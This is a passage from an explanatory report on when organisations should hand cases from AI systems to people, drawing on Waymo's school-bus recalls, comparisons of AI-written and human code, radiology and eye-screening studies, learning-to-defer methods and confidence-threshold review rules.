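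Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After the update, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop sign out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

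This kind of error has no close human equivalent. A person might pass a school bus out of impatience or inattention, but that lapse does not spread to other drivers, while the update put the same fault into 3,067 vehicles. A company can also correct a shared fault everywhere at once, and Waymo updated all of these vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later, however, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

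At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin one morning in January 2026. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Waymo had added a person to help with doubtful cases like this one, but the assistant's wrong answer reversed the car's correct decision to stop.

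Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so the incident is poor evidence that people handle school buses better. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to turn the number of violations into an error rate. Without that rate and the same rate for people, the violations show that Waymo's vehicles failed repeatedly, but not that they did worse than human drivers.

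Other recalls in 2026 also involved roads that were unsafe or where the usual rules did not apply. On faster roads, the cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). According to a separate NHTSA notice, cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). Waymo's benchmark comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed a weakness on freeways.

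Crash counts can also overstate driving errors. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries, according to an NHTSA investigation notice. That counts as an injury crash even if no driver could have stopped in time, while the car that drove around the bus in Atlanta isn't counted because it didn't crash.

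### Defects in AI-written and human-written code

In software, the comparison by type of error covers a very large number of examples but gives less information about what went wrong in use. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by human developers and three AI models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder). They sorted ordinary defects by the kind of correction needed, using Orthogonal Defect Classification, and security flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of known weaknesses.

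The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive, and it more often contained unused code and leftover debugging instructions. The human-written code was more complex and had more problems that make software hard to maintain, but the AI-written code had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. A simple count of defects would treat a vulnerability that could let an attacker steal data the same as an unused variable. If AI models repeat the same vulnerable pattern in many programs, an attacker who finds it once could exploit it widely, much as one faulty update affected all of Waymo's cars.

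*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) sets out a similar comparison that adds the language C. For each language, one program scans the code for defects and another, Semgrep, searches for security weaknesses, which the researchers group by severity. These scanners check code without running it. They can flag harmless code and miss code that runs but calculates the wrong result, such as a payroll program that applies last year's tax rate. The number of warnings is not an error rate, because no one has compared the code's output with a correct answer.

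Defect counts by type also can't show whether a person doing the same task would have avoided the AI's vulnerability. The three models tested in 2025 now have successors, whose defects may differ.

### When fewer errors include more of the worst kind

Chest X-rays provide the clearest evidence that an AI can make fewer errors than people in total but more of the most serious ones. If the Danish hospitals had set the AI's sensitivity at 90%, it would have missed about 123 abnormal X-rays, fewer than the 158 missed in the reports, but it would still have had more critical misses than the reports did. A hospital that compared only the totals would have seen an improvement. The evidence on software is similar, since AI-written code was worse on high-risk vulnerabilities and better on maintainability, but scanner warnings are a weaker measure of harm than a specialist's grading.

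The breast-screening trial found no such trade-off. Women in the AI group had more cancers detected, and neither interval cancers overall nor the aggressive subtypes increased. But radiologists still read every mammogram and could correct the AI's worst errors before they affected a patient. In the Danish study, Plesner's team assessed the AI tool's answers alone, so no radiologist could correct them. That difference could explain why only one comparison found a worse category of error, even if the two AI systems made equally dangerous errors on their own.

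Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes of every type in the table than human drivers, but they might still do worse around school buses. Checking this would require comparing the number of illegal passes per stopped bus for Waymo's cars and human drivers, and repeating the comparison after each major software update, because an update can change how the whole fleet behaves.

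## When does a difference in errors justify giving a case to a person?

An organisation should hand a type of case to a person when the errors this prevents are worth more than the person's time. For each case of that type, the condition is:

(AI error rate × cost of an AI error) − (human error rate × cost of a human error) > cost of the person's time

In the head-scan example, the AI is wrong on 40% of type B scans (patients who have had brain surgery) and the person on 15%. Giving a type B scan to the person therefore prevents 0.25 errors on average. If every error costs the same, this is worthwhile when the person's reading costs less than a quarter as much as an error. A hospital that pays £30 for a reading should give these scans to the person if an error costs it more than £120.

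The AI is wrong on 2.5% of type A scans and the person on 11.25%, so giving these scans to the person would add errors. Even if the person's reading were free, this would be justified only if an AI error did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a human one (11.25 / 2.5). If the hospital has to pay for the reading, the ratio would need to be higher.

| Who decides | Errors in 1,000 scans | Scans a person reads |
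|---|---|---|
| The AI, on every scan | 100 | 0 |
| The person, on every scan | 120 | 1,000 |
| The AI on type A, the person on type B | 50 | 200 |
| A perfect chooser between both answers | 40 | 1,000 |

Sending only type B cases to the person halves the AI's errors. It also achieves most of the improvement that would come from choosing perfectly between the AI and the person in each case, with a fifth of the reading.

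These figures give a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight. On type B, the AI's 80 errors include five missed bleeds and the person's 30 include ten. If a missed bleed is five times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's errors are equivalent to 100 false alarms and the person's to 70. Handing over the scans then avoids the equivalent of 0.15 false alarms per scan, so it is justified only if a person's reading costs less than that. Giving missed bleeds more weight reduces the benefit further.

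Handing a case to a person also loses the information the AI had about it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which an AI has one piece of information, such as vital signs, and an expert has another, such as what the patient said. Neither is right more than half the time, so no way of dividing cases between them gets more than half right. A model given both pieces of information is right every time. So when people's knowledge can be written down, asking them for it may be better than asking them to decide.

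### When the person reviews the AI's answer

After a handover, nobody checks the cases that the AI keeps. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) calls an AI that acts without review a delegate, and points out that some tasks leave no alternative because there is no time to communicate before each action. Where there is time, a person can review the AI's answers instead, and the condition changes:

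(AI errors corrected × their cost) − (right answers wrongly overridden × their cost) > cost of the reviews

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. On the 200 type B scans, that means 40 corrections and 6 new errors, a net gain of 34, or 0.17 per review. On the 800 type A scans, it means 10 corrections and 39 new errors, so review does harm even before counting its cost. The AI gets 39 type A scans right for every one it gets wrong, so the reviewer has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. At that correction rate, review reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than 1.3% of the right answers on type A, or fewer than a third on type B.

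Handing type B scans to a person prevents 50 errors, while this review prevents only 34. Review is still the better choice if it is so much quicker than a fresh reading that the time saved per scan is worth more than preventing 0.08 of an error.

*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 cost studies, one of which compared three ways of running Singapore's national eye screening programme. Screening cost $77 per patient per year when people graded the photographs, $66 when an AI did, and $62 when people checked only the photographs that the AI had marked as diseased. All three methods found 89.9% of the disease, but the AI alone raised a false alarm for 18.2% of healthy patients, compared with 0.4% after the check. The check therefore saved more than it cost,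 presumably by avoiding needless visits to specialists. It could not catch disease that the AI had missed, because nobody looked at the photographs the AI had marked as healthy.

The result depends on local prices. According to *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* (2023), the cost of human graders, the false-alarm rates and the cost of the computer systems most influenced the comparison.

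Review also becomes less useful when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who treat the AI's answer as independent of their own view, and so count shared evidence twice. In this model, if most of the evidence is shared, the AI alone does best whenever it is more accurate than the person. With moderate overlap, the AI alone does best only if it is more accurate by some margin. Below that margin, a person with the AI's help does better than either alone.

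### Dividing a fixed amount of human time

Raghu and colleagues set out this allocation problem in a general form. They gave the planner a fixed budget of human effort, B, instead of a price for each reading. The planner chooses a set of cases S for the algorithm and a set T for people, and decides how much effort k to spend on each case in T, so as to minimise:

Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k) over T, with total effort no greater than B

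Here g(x) is the algorithm's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) is the human error after k units of effort, such as k doctors' readings. Comparing average error rates covers only the two extreme solutions, in which S contains every case or none.

They gave each case a *triage score*, the expected human error minus the expected algorithm error, and assigned the cases with the highest scores to the algorithm. In the head-scan example, the score is +8.75 percentage points for type A and −25 for type B, so the algorithm gets type A. If people could read only 100 scans, all 100 would be type B, and the hospital would end up with about 75 errors.

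In the eye-disease data, dividing the work between doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of the photographs. To find such photographs, Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict where doctors would disagree with each other and another to predict where the algorithm would disagree with the doctors. Ranking the photographs by the actual errors reduced the error rate much further. That ranking is impossible in practice because it requires the correct answers, but the result shows that poor prediction of errors was substantially reducing accuracy.

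The time the algorithm frees up can matter as much as the choice of cases. If the algorithm takes half the photographs, the same budget pays for two readings of each remaining one. In the head-scan example, a hospital that used to read all 1,000 scans could read each type B scan five times. Even with only three readers, if their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 6% of these scans, or 12 instead of 30. There would be no gain if the hospital cut its staff when the software arrived.

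### How much worse is a machine's error?

The 4.5 in the type A calculation is a value of λ, the extra weight that Raghu and colleagues put on the algorithm's errors. Increasing λ gives no reason to send a person the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors. Using the algorithm's own uncertainty, they found an error-free set containing 35% of the photographs. Using the trained networks, they found one containing 44%. But these sets are fragile. In one of three runs on a second collection of photographs, two misplaced errors cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

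A survey at a Danish hospital gives a rough idea of the weight people might choose. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked radiology staff how often people and AI could acceptably be wrong about arthritis of the knee. The 44 answers averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Dividing the first by the second gives a weight of about 1.7, far too low to move type A to a person. The poll was informal and the answers varied widely. The staff's average limit for AI was also lower than the error rates found in earlier tests, which were 13% for the algorithm and 10% to 14% for people.

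Not all patients want an AI's errors to count for more than a human's. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026), patients ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared about the error rate and about having a second reader, much less about whether a human or an AI decided, and hardly at all about whether the second reader was human. But Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. Most felt that it is human to make mistakes and that technology in healthcare should not make them.

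Two of the women gave a different reason. They said an AI's mistakes could be systematic and therefore catastrophic, while one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day. This is a good argument for caution, but giving every error more weight is a poor way to address the risk of one fault affecting a whole fleet or hospital chain at once. That risk depends on how errors cluster, which can differ greatly between two systems with the same average error rate. The hospital could instead estimate the chance and size of a shared failure separately, and pay for monitoring that would detect one early.

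### Testing whether people add anything

The handover rule requires error rates for each case type, which an organisation may not have. A weaker test checks only whether people have information that the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, using pairs of cases that are identical in all the data the algorithm receives. For example, if doctors made different decisions about two patients with identical data, the researchers swap the decisions. If the doctors had no extra information, the swap would be as likely to improve the results as to worsen them.

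One study compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit with a standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient, using 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. An admission counted as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment, died or came back to hospital within 30 days. By that measure, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have found only 73% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

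Among 1,000 matched pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. In the other pairs, a swap would not have changed the number of errors because the decisions or the outcomes were the same. When the researchers made random swaps in 1,000 copies of the data, none did as well as the doctors' real decisions. With only 100 pairs, swaps would have added errors in 5 and removed them in 1, and the result was not significant (p = 0.061).

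A person can pass this test while being less accurate than the algorithm. Take 100 patients who look the same to the algorithm, of whom 80 need admission. The algorithm admits all 100 and is right on 80. A doctor is right on only 70:

| | Needed admission | Did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor admits** | 56 | 6 |
| **Doctor discharges** | 24 | 14 |

Of the patients the doctor would admit, 90% needed admission, compared with 63% of those the doctor would discharge. The doctor's judgement therefore contains information that the algorithm lacks. But following it would reduce needless admissions from 20 to 6 and cause 24 wrongful discharges. This is worthwhile only if a needless admission is more than 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful discharge (24 / 14), which is unlikely for a serious bleed. Passing the test shows that people's judgement could improve decisions, but not that people should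 make them.

Exact matches are rare when the input is an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that look the same to a whole set of algorithms. In such a group, no algorithm's prediction f(X) has more than a negligible relationship with the true outcome Y:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

If the human judgement H still varies with the outcome Y inside the group, a simple formula based on H has a lower average squared error than any of the algorithms, by at least 4 × Cov(H, Y)² − 2α. Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. In the table above, the covariance is 0.56 − 0.62 × 0.80 = 0.064. With α at zero, using the doctor's judgement would reduce a squared error of 0.16 by at least 0.016, though it might not change any decisions.

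Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested this on 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms and three radiologists. On 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists correctly cleared some of the patients in this group who didn't have it, and did better than every algorithm on a correlation measure that gives no credit for always answering yes. The published rates imply these counts:

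| | False alarms | Missed cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 22 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 34 | 7 | 41 |

So handing the group over would have prevented one error at best, with fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, and the paper describes the result as a lower limit on what they could add. A radiologist who knew the patient's history might do better. But the reference answers were the majority view of five other radiologists, so any mistake common to radiologists counted in favour of those being tested.

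The same paper describes a case with a wider gap in accuracy. People looked at photographs of teams who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had got out. The best group of people was right 67.3% of the time, and a model was right 72.2% of the time. People's guesses still predicted the outcome among photographs that the model scored alike.

If people do better than the algorithm, an organisation can also try to give the algorithm the information it lacks. For example, the bleeding score doesn't account for blood-thinning drugs, which a doctor can ask about. Adding that question might be an easy way to remove part of the doctors' advantage.

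### Small groups and costs that nobody can compare

All of these calculations need enough cases of each type. If a reading by a person costs a hospital a tenth as much as an error, a handover is worth the money when it prevents more than 0.1 errors on average. With 200 type B scans, the 95% interval for the errors prevented per handover runs from about 0.18 to 0.32, so the hospital can safely hand these scans over. With 20 scans in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.46, and the hospital could not tell whether the true figure was above 0.1.

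Finer groups make this worse. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine facts in the risk score. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. They could show that doctors added information on average, but not for which patients. Grouping patients that a family of simple algorithms could not tell apart reduced the number of groups to seven. Doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, but using those decisions did not significantly reduce the squared error over all patients.

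With seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone, or ask the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues discarded each policy that another matched or beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to the hospital. One of the remaining policies automated 7.6% of decisions and matched the doctors, admitting 99.7% of the patients who needed it and 77.0% of those who didn't. Another automated 86% of decisions and admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed it and 53.6% of those who didn't. If 42% of patients need admission, as in the full data, the second policy would wrongly discharge about 10 more patients in every 1,000 than the first and avoid about 136 needless admissions. The hospital has to decide whether avoiding about 14 needless admissions justifies one more wrongful discharge. Clinical guidelines require such rules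 to find at least 99% of the patients who need admission, which excludes the second policy.

A limit on errors is often easier to agree on than a price for them. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use such a limit for systems in which one AI writes answers and another checks them. Experts first judge a sample of the outputs. Among the policies that pass a statistical test of the error limit, the method then picks the one that releases the most answers without human review. A simpler rule, which released answers that the checker scored highly several times in a row, either broke a 5% limit or automated no more than 1.3% of the tasks.

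### When the handover changes the person

The rule must use the human error rate after the handover, which may differ from the one in the original comparison. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that an AI had passed on. People were right on 75% when the two kinds of galaxy were equally common, but on only 65% or 66% when one kind made up nine-tenths of the set. Their accuracy fell on the common kind. For example, people recognised smooth galaxies 72% of the time in the even set, but 62% of the time when nearly every image was smooth. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have doubted themselves and switched when they shouldn't have.

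The participants were not experts, and nobody had told them to expect a lopsided set, so a warning might reduce the effect. If radiologists who saw only type B scans became 10 percentage points less accurate, they would be wrong on 25% of them. The handover would then prevent 0.15 errors per scan instead of 0.25, and total errors would be 70 instead of 50, still fewer than the AI's 100. But if the radiologists' original advantage over the AI were less than 10 points, the same drop would make the handover increase errors.

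Human accuracy also varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Under the usual rule in research on deferral, a case goes to a person when they are at least as likely as the AI to be right. This is the handover rule when all errors are equally serious and the person's time is not counted. Mou and colleagues let the person's likelihood of being right depend on the time as well as the case, so the same scan could go to a radiologist at eight o'clock and stay with the AI at noon. Their system uses the person's recent right and wrong answers to estimate their current accuracy, and it outperformed the usual rule in tests with simulated experts. A hospital could use it only if someone checked the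 radiologists' answers soon enough to keep the estimate current.

People may also make different kinds of errors when they no longer see the AI's answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease with the help of an AI. The researchers hid 28 of the AI's 135 predictions from some of the clinicians. On those 28, the AI was right only 10% of the time on average. Hiding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more disease. A hospital that considers a missed disease several times worse than a false alarm might therefore have to reject the change, even though it would be an improvement if every error counted equally.

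## Can the cases that need a person be identified in advance?

The handover rule relies on error rates from past cases. When a new head scan arrives, nobody knows yet whether the AI is wrong, but the hospital has to decide whether a person should read it. One rule is to send every type B scan to a person. Other rules choose cases by the AI's confidence, or by patterns in past cases that both the AI and people have judged.

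### Review below a confidence threshold

Many AI systems can attach a confidence to each answer, such as 85%. An organisation can turn this into a rule in four steps:

1. Run the AI on cases with known answers, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. For each possible threshold, work out how many cases the AI would keep and how often it was right on them.
3. Choose the threshold that reaches the required accuracy with the least human review.
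4. Fix that threshold and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

The accuracy of the AI and the reviewers together is:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the AI keeps, a is its accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. If the AI keeps 70% of cases and is right on 84% of them, and reviewers are right on 90% of the others, reliability is 0.588 + 0.27, or about 86%.

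Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied this method to 16 AI systems. They work mainly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The systems answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 had to pass on a third more cases to qualify at a target of 76% reliability:

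| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half it was more confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Share of its errors in the other half | 62% | 70% |
| Cases passed to reviewers | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation −0.12), so an organisation can't infer it from an accuracy ranking. Even Sonnet 5 was wrong on about one in six cases in the half it was more confident about. If people reviewed only the other half, about 8% of all cases would be errors that nobody reviewed.

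### The held-out test and the missing reviewers

The threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually owes something to luck, so Chatrath and colleagues split the 750 cases at random into two halves. They chose each threshold on the first half, aiming for 81% instead of 76% to leave a margin, and then tested it unchanged on the second half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its estimated reliability, at 95% confidence, was at least 76%. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with a margin passed this test, compared with only 46% of those chosen without one. GLM-5.2 referred just 10.9% of cases to a person and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end was 72.5%.

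The margin is one reason both systems in the table ended up well above 76%. Another is that systems tend to state confidence in round numbers, which leaves few places to put a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and the only threshold that met its target sent every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and better at ranking its own answers, yet it sent 61.9% of cases to a person, compared with MiniMax's 33.9%, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues call the review rate at a single target a noisy summary, and some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 may come from where their thresholds happened to fall.

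Under the same assumptions, if GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had picked cases for review at random, each would have had to pass almost half of its cases to a person to reach 81%. Picking cases by confidence instead reduced the share needing review by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

The weakest part of the study is that it didn't test human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases they received, whichever cases those were. But reviewers receive the cases that the AI is unsure about, and they may find those cases hard too. Automation bias may lower their accuracy further. According to the last row of the table, Sonnet 5's rule would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would fail if their accuracy fell just below 80.5%.

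### Asking a model which questions are hard

It would be cheaper to ask a model which questions it finds hard before it answers any of them, and give those to a person from the start. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models an exam of 60 graduate-level economics problems. In a separate request, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between the ratings and accuracy was only −0.185. Akimitsu also tested a second version of each problem with an irrelevant passage added:

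| Model's difficulty rating | Share of ratings | Accuracy | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 26% | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 29% | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 28% | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 17% | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could recognise the hardest problems, but they did no better on the problems they rated easiest than on the next group. If people took over the problems in the last row, they would be doing 17% of the work, which contains 27% of the errors. The first two rows would still contain 45% of the errors.

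The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy, which a person would be least likely to check. Part of this pattern arises because accuracy could not fall on problems that the model had never got right even without the passage. These made up 42% of the problems in the last row but only 14% in the first. When Akimitsu left them out, the pattern was weaker and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

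The wrong answers also showed few warning signs. With the passage added, models explained their answers and reached conclusions that followed from their reasoning about as often as before. Five attempts at the same problem also agreed about as often, so sending a case to a person whenever attempts disagreed would have missed most of the added errors.

This is stronger evidence against asking in advance than against using confidence after the model has answered, since working through a problem can reveal that it is hard. The correlation also pools 38 models that may use the scale differently, so it could hide a model that ranks its own problems fairly well. Because no people took the exam, the study can't show whether handing any of the problems to a person would have helped.

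### Trusting whoever is more confident

When a person and an AI have both judged a case, an organisation could follow whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, this can make decisions worse even if both are perfectly *calibrated*. Being calibrated means that when either gives a 90% probability of yes, the answer is yes in 90% of those cases.

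A rule here takes the parties' probabilities for a case and gives a yes or a no. According to the theorem, any rule that doesn't in effect always follow the same party will do worse than every party on some possible set of cases.

Twenty invented cases show how this can happen:

| Cases | AI's probability of yes | Person's probability of yes | Correct answer | AI right | Person right | More confident party right |
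|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes on all 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes on 3, no on 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **20** | | | | **16** | **16** | **15** |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives a probability of 0.9 on ten cases, nine of which are yes, and 0.3 on another ten, three of which are yes. In the two split cases, one party gives 0.9, the other gives 0.3, and the correct answer is no. The rule selects the answer of the party that gives 0.9, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.3 is, so it gets both cases wrong. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.6, which leads to the same two errors.

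Answering no on the split cases would get 17 right, but to choose that rule an organisation would need to know how such cases usually turn out. Suppose the answer to both split cases had been yes, and yes had been correct on eight of the first nine cases and two of the next nine. Both parties would still be calibrated and still get 16 right each. But following the more confident party would now get 17 right, and answering no on the split cases would get 15. The probabilities are the same in both versions, so no one could tell from them which rule to use.

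Calibration is hard to rely on because it is an average. In the first version, a party that gives 0.9 is right nine times out of ten overall, but never when the other party gives 0.3. Peng and colleagues use the same idea in their proof. If a rule doesn't always follow the same party, then for each party there is some combination of probabilities where the rule contradicts it. For each party, they construct a set of cases in which the rule is wrong to do so, and then combine these sets so that the rule does worse than every party.

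The theorem allows an exception for obvious errors. If a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is always right. So one party can make the decisions while the other steps in only when it is certain, as a radiologist might on seeing that the AI has analysed the wrong patient's scan. A probability of 0.95 is not enough. People who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so a hospital that relies on this exception should check how often its radiologists' "certain" corrections are right.

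Because the theorem covers the worst case, it doesn't show how often these rules fail in practice. Peng and colleagues point to two conditions under which combining judgements can succeed. One is independence, which an organisation can't count on because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. The other is joint data, meaning records of both parties' answers and the correct ones. Chatrath and colleagues had this information for the AI but not for people, so they used their assumed 90% instead. If real reviewers were weak on the cases the AI passed on, review could lower accuracy, and the held-out test would not show it.

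### Rules trained on both sets of outcomes

*Learning to defer* uses joint data to train the rule itself. Each training case includes the information the AI receives, the correct answer, and a person's answer. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a model to produce both an answer and a probability, s, of passing the case to a person. Training minimises the sum over all cases of:

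(1 − s) × loss from the model's answer + s × loss from the person's answer

If the person did better than the model on a case, training raises s for similar cases, and if the model did better, training lowers it. A penalty for each case passed on can account for the person's time. The method reduces to a confidence threshold when people are equally good at every case. Training the answers and the passing rule together also lets training focus on the cases the model will keep, though the model may then become worse at the others.

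Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat "pass to a person" as one more possible answer. On a head scan, the model divides 100% between "bleed", "no bleed" and "pass", and takes the option with the largest share. The loss for each training case is:

−log(share for the correct answer) − log(share for "pass")

The second term counts only if the person was right on that case. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the usual deferral rule, which gives each case to the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right.

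Suppose the model in the head-scan example knew only its own answer and the scan's type. Training would lead to these shares:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 52% | 32% |
| The opposite answer | 1% | 22% |
| Pass to a person | 47% | 46% |

Each share is proportional to the chance that the option is right. The AI keeps type A scans because it has a 97.5% chance of being right, compared with 88.75% for the person. Type B scans go to the person, who has an 85% chance of being right, compared with 60% for the AI. A real model would use the whole image and might find scans within type B that it could safely keep.

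The main difficulty is collecting the data. People have to judge many cases that the AI would handle well, or the rule can't learn where people do worse than the AI. Once the rule is running, the hospital gets no human answers for the scans that the AI handles, so it won't notice if people become better at them unless it sends people a random sample. A rule trained on one group of radiologists may not suit another. The data may also not be enough to predict errors well, as Raghu and colleagues found with eye photographs.

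### Rules based on case type

A hospital can set up a case-type rule without training a model. The hospital measures how often the AI and people are wrong on each type of case, then applies the handover rule to each type. Staff can follow the resulting written list, and an inspector can check whether they did. A case-type rule also works when the AI gives every case the same confidence rating.

Such a rule is coarse, though. People would read all 200 type B scans, although the AI is right on 120 of them, and the AI's 20 errors on type A would remain. Dividing the scans into finer types may not help, because the cases an AI fails can look just like those it gets right, as in *Humanity's First Exam*. A hospital could combine the two kinds of rule by having people read all type B scans and the type A scans on which the AI is least confident.

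Utah combines a list of permitted medicines with an initial phase of doctor review in a pilot that lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to IT Brief UK, the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes some others, including drugs for pain and ADHD. Doctors stop reviewing renewals in a category of medicine once the AI has passed the initial phase for that category. Listing the medicines the AI may renew is safer than listing those it may not, because a medicine that nobody considered goes to a doctor by default.

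Within the list, the AI refers a request to a doctor if, for example, a laboratory test is missing. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports early results in which the AI recommended renewing 72% of prescriptions and referred 28%. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. They agreed with 91% of the renewals, or 97% after a second doctor reviewed them. So in every 100 requests, about nine referrals were probably unnecessary, and doctors disputed between two and seven renewals. The rise from 91% to 97% suggests that many of the first doctor's objections did not reflect errors by the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results came too late for some, and that the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

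### How long a rule stays valid

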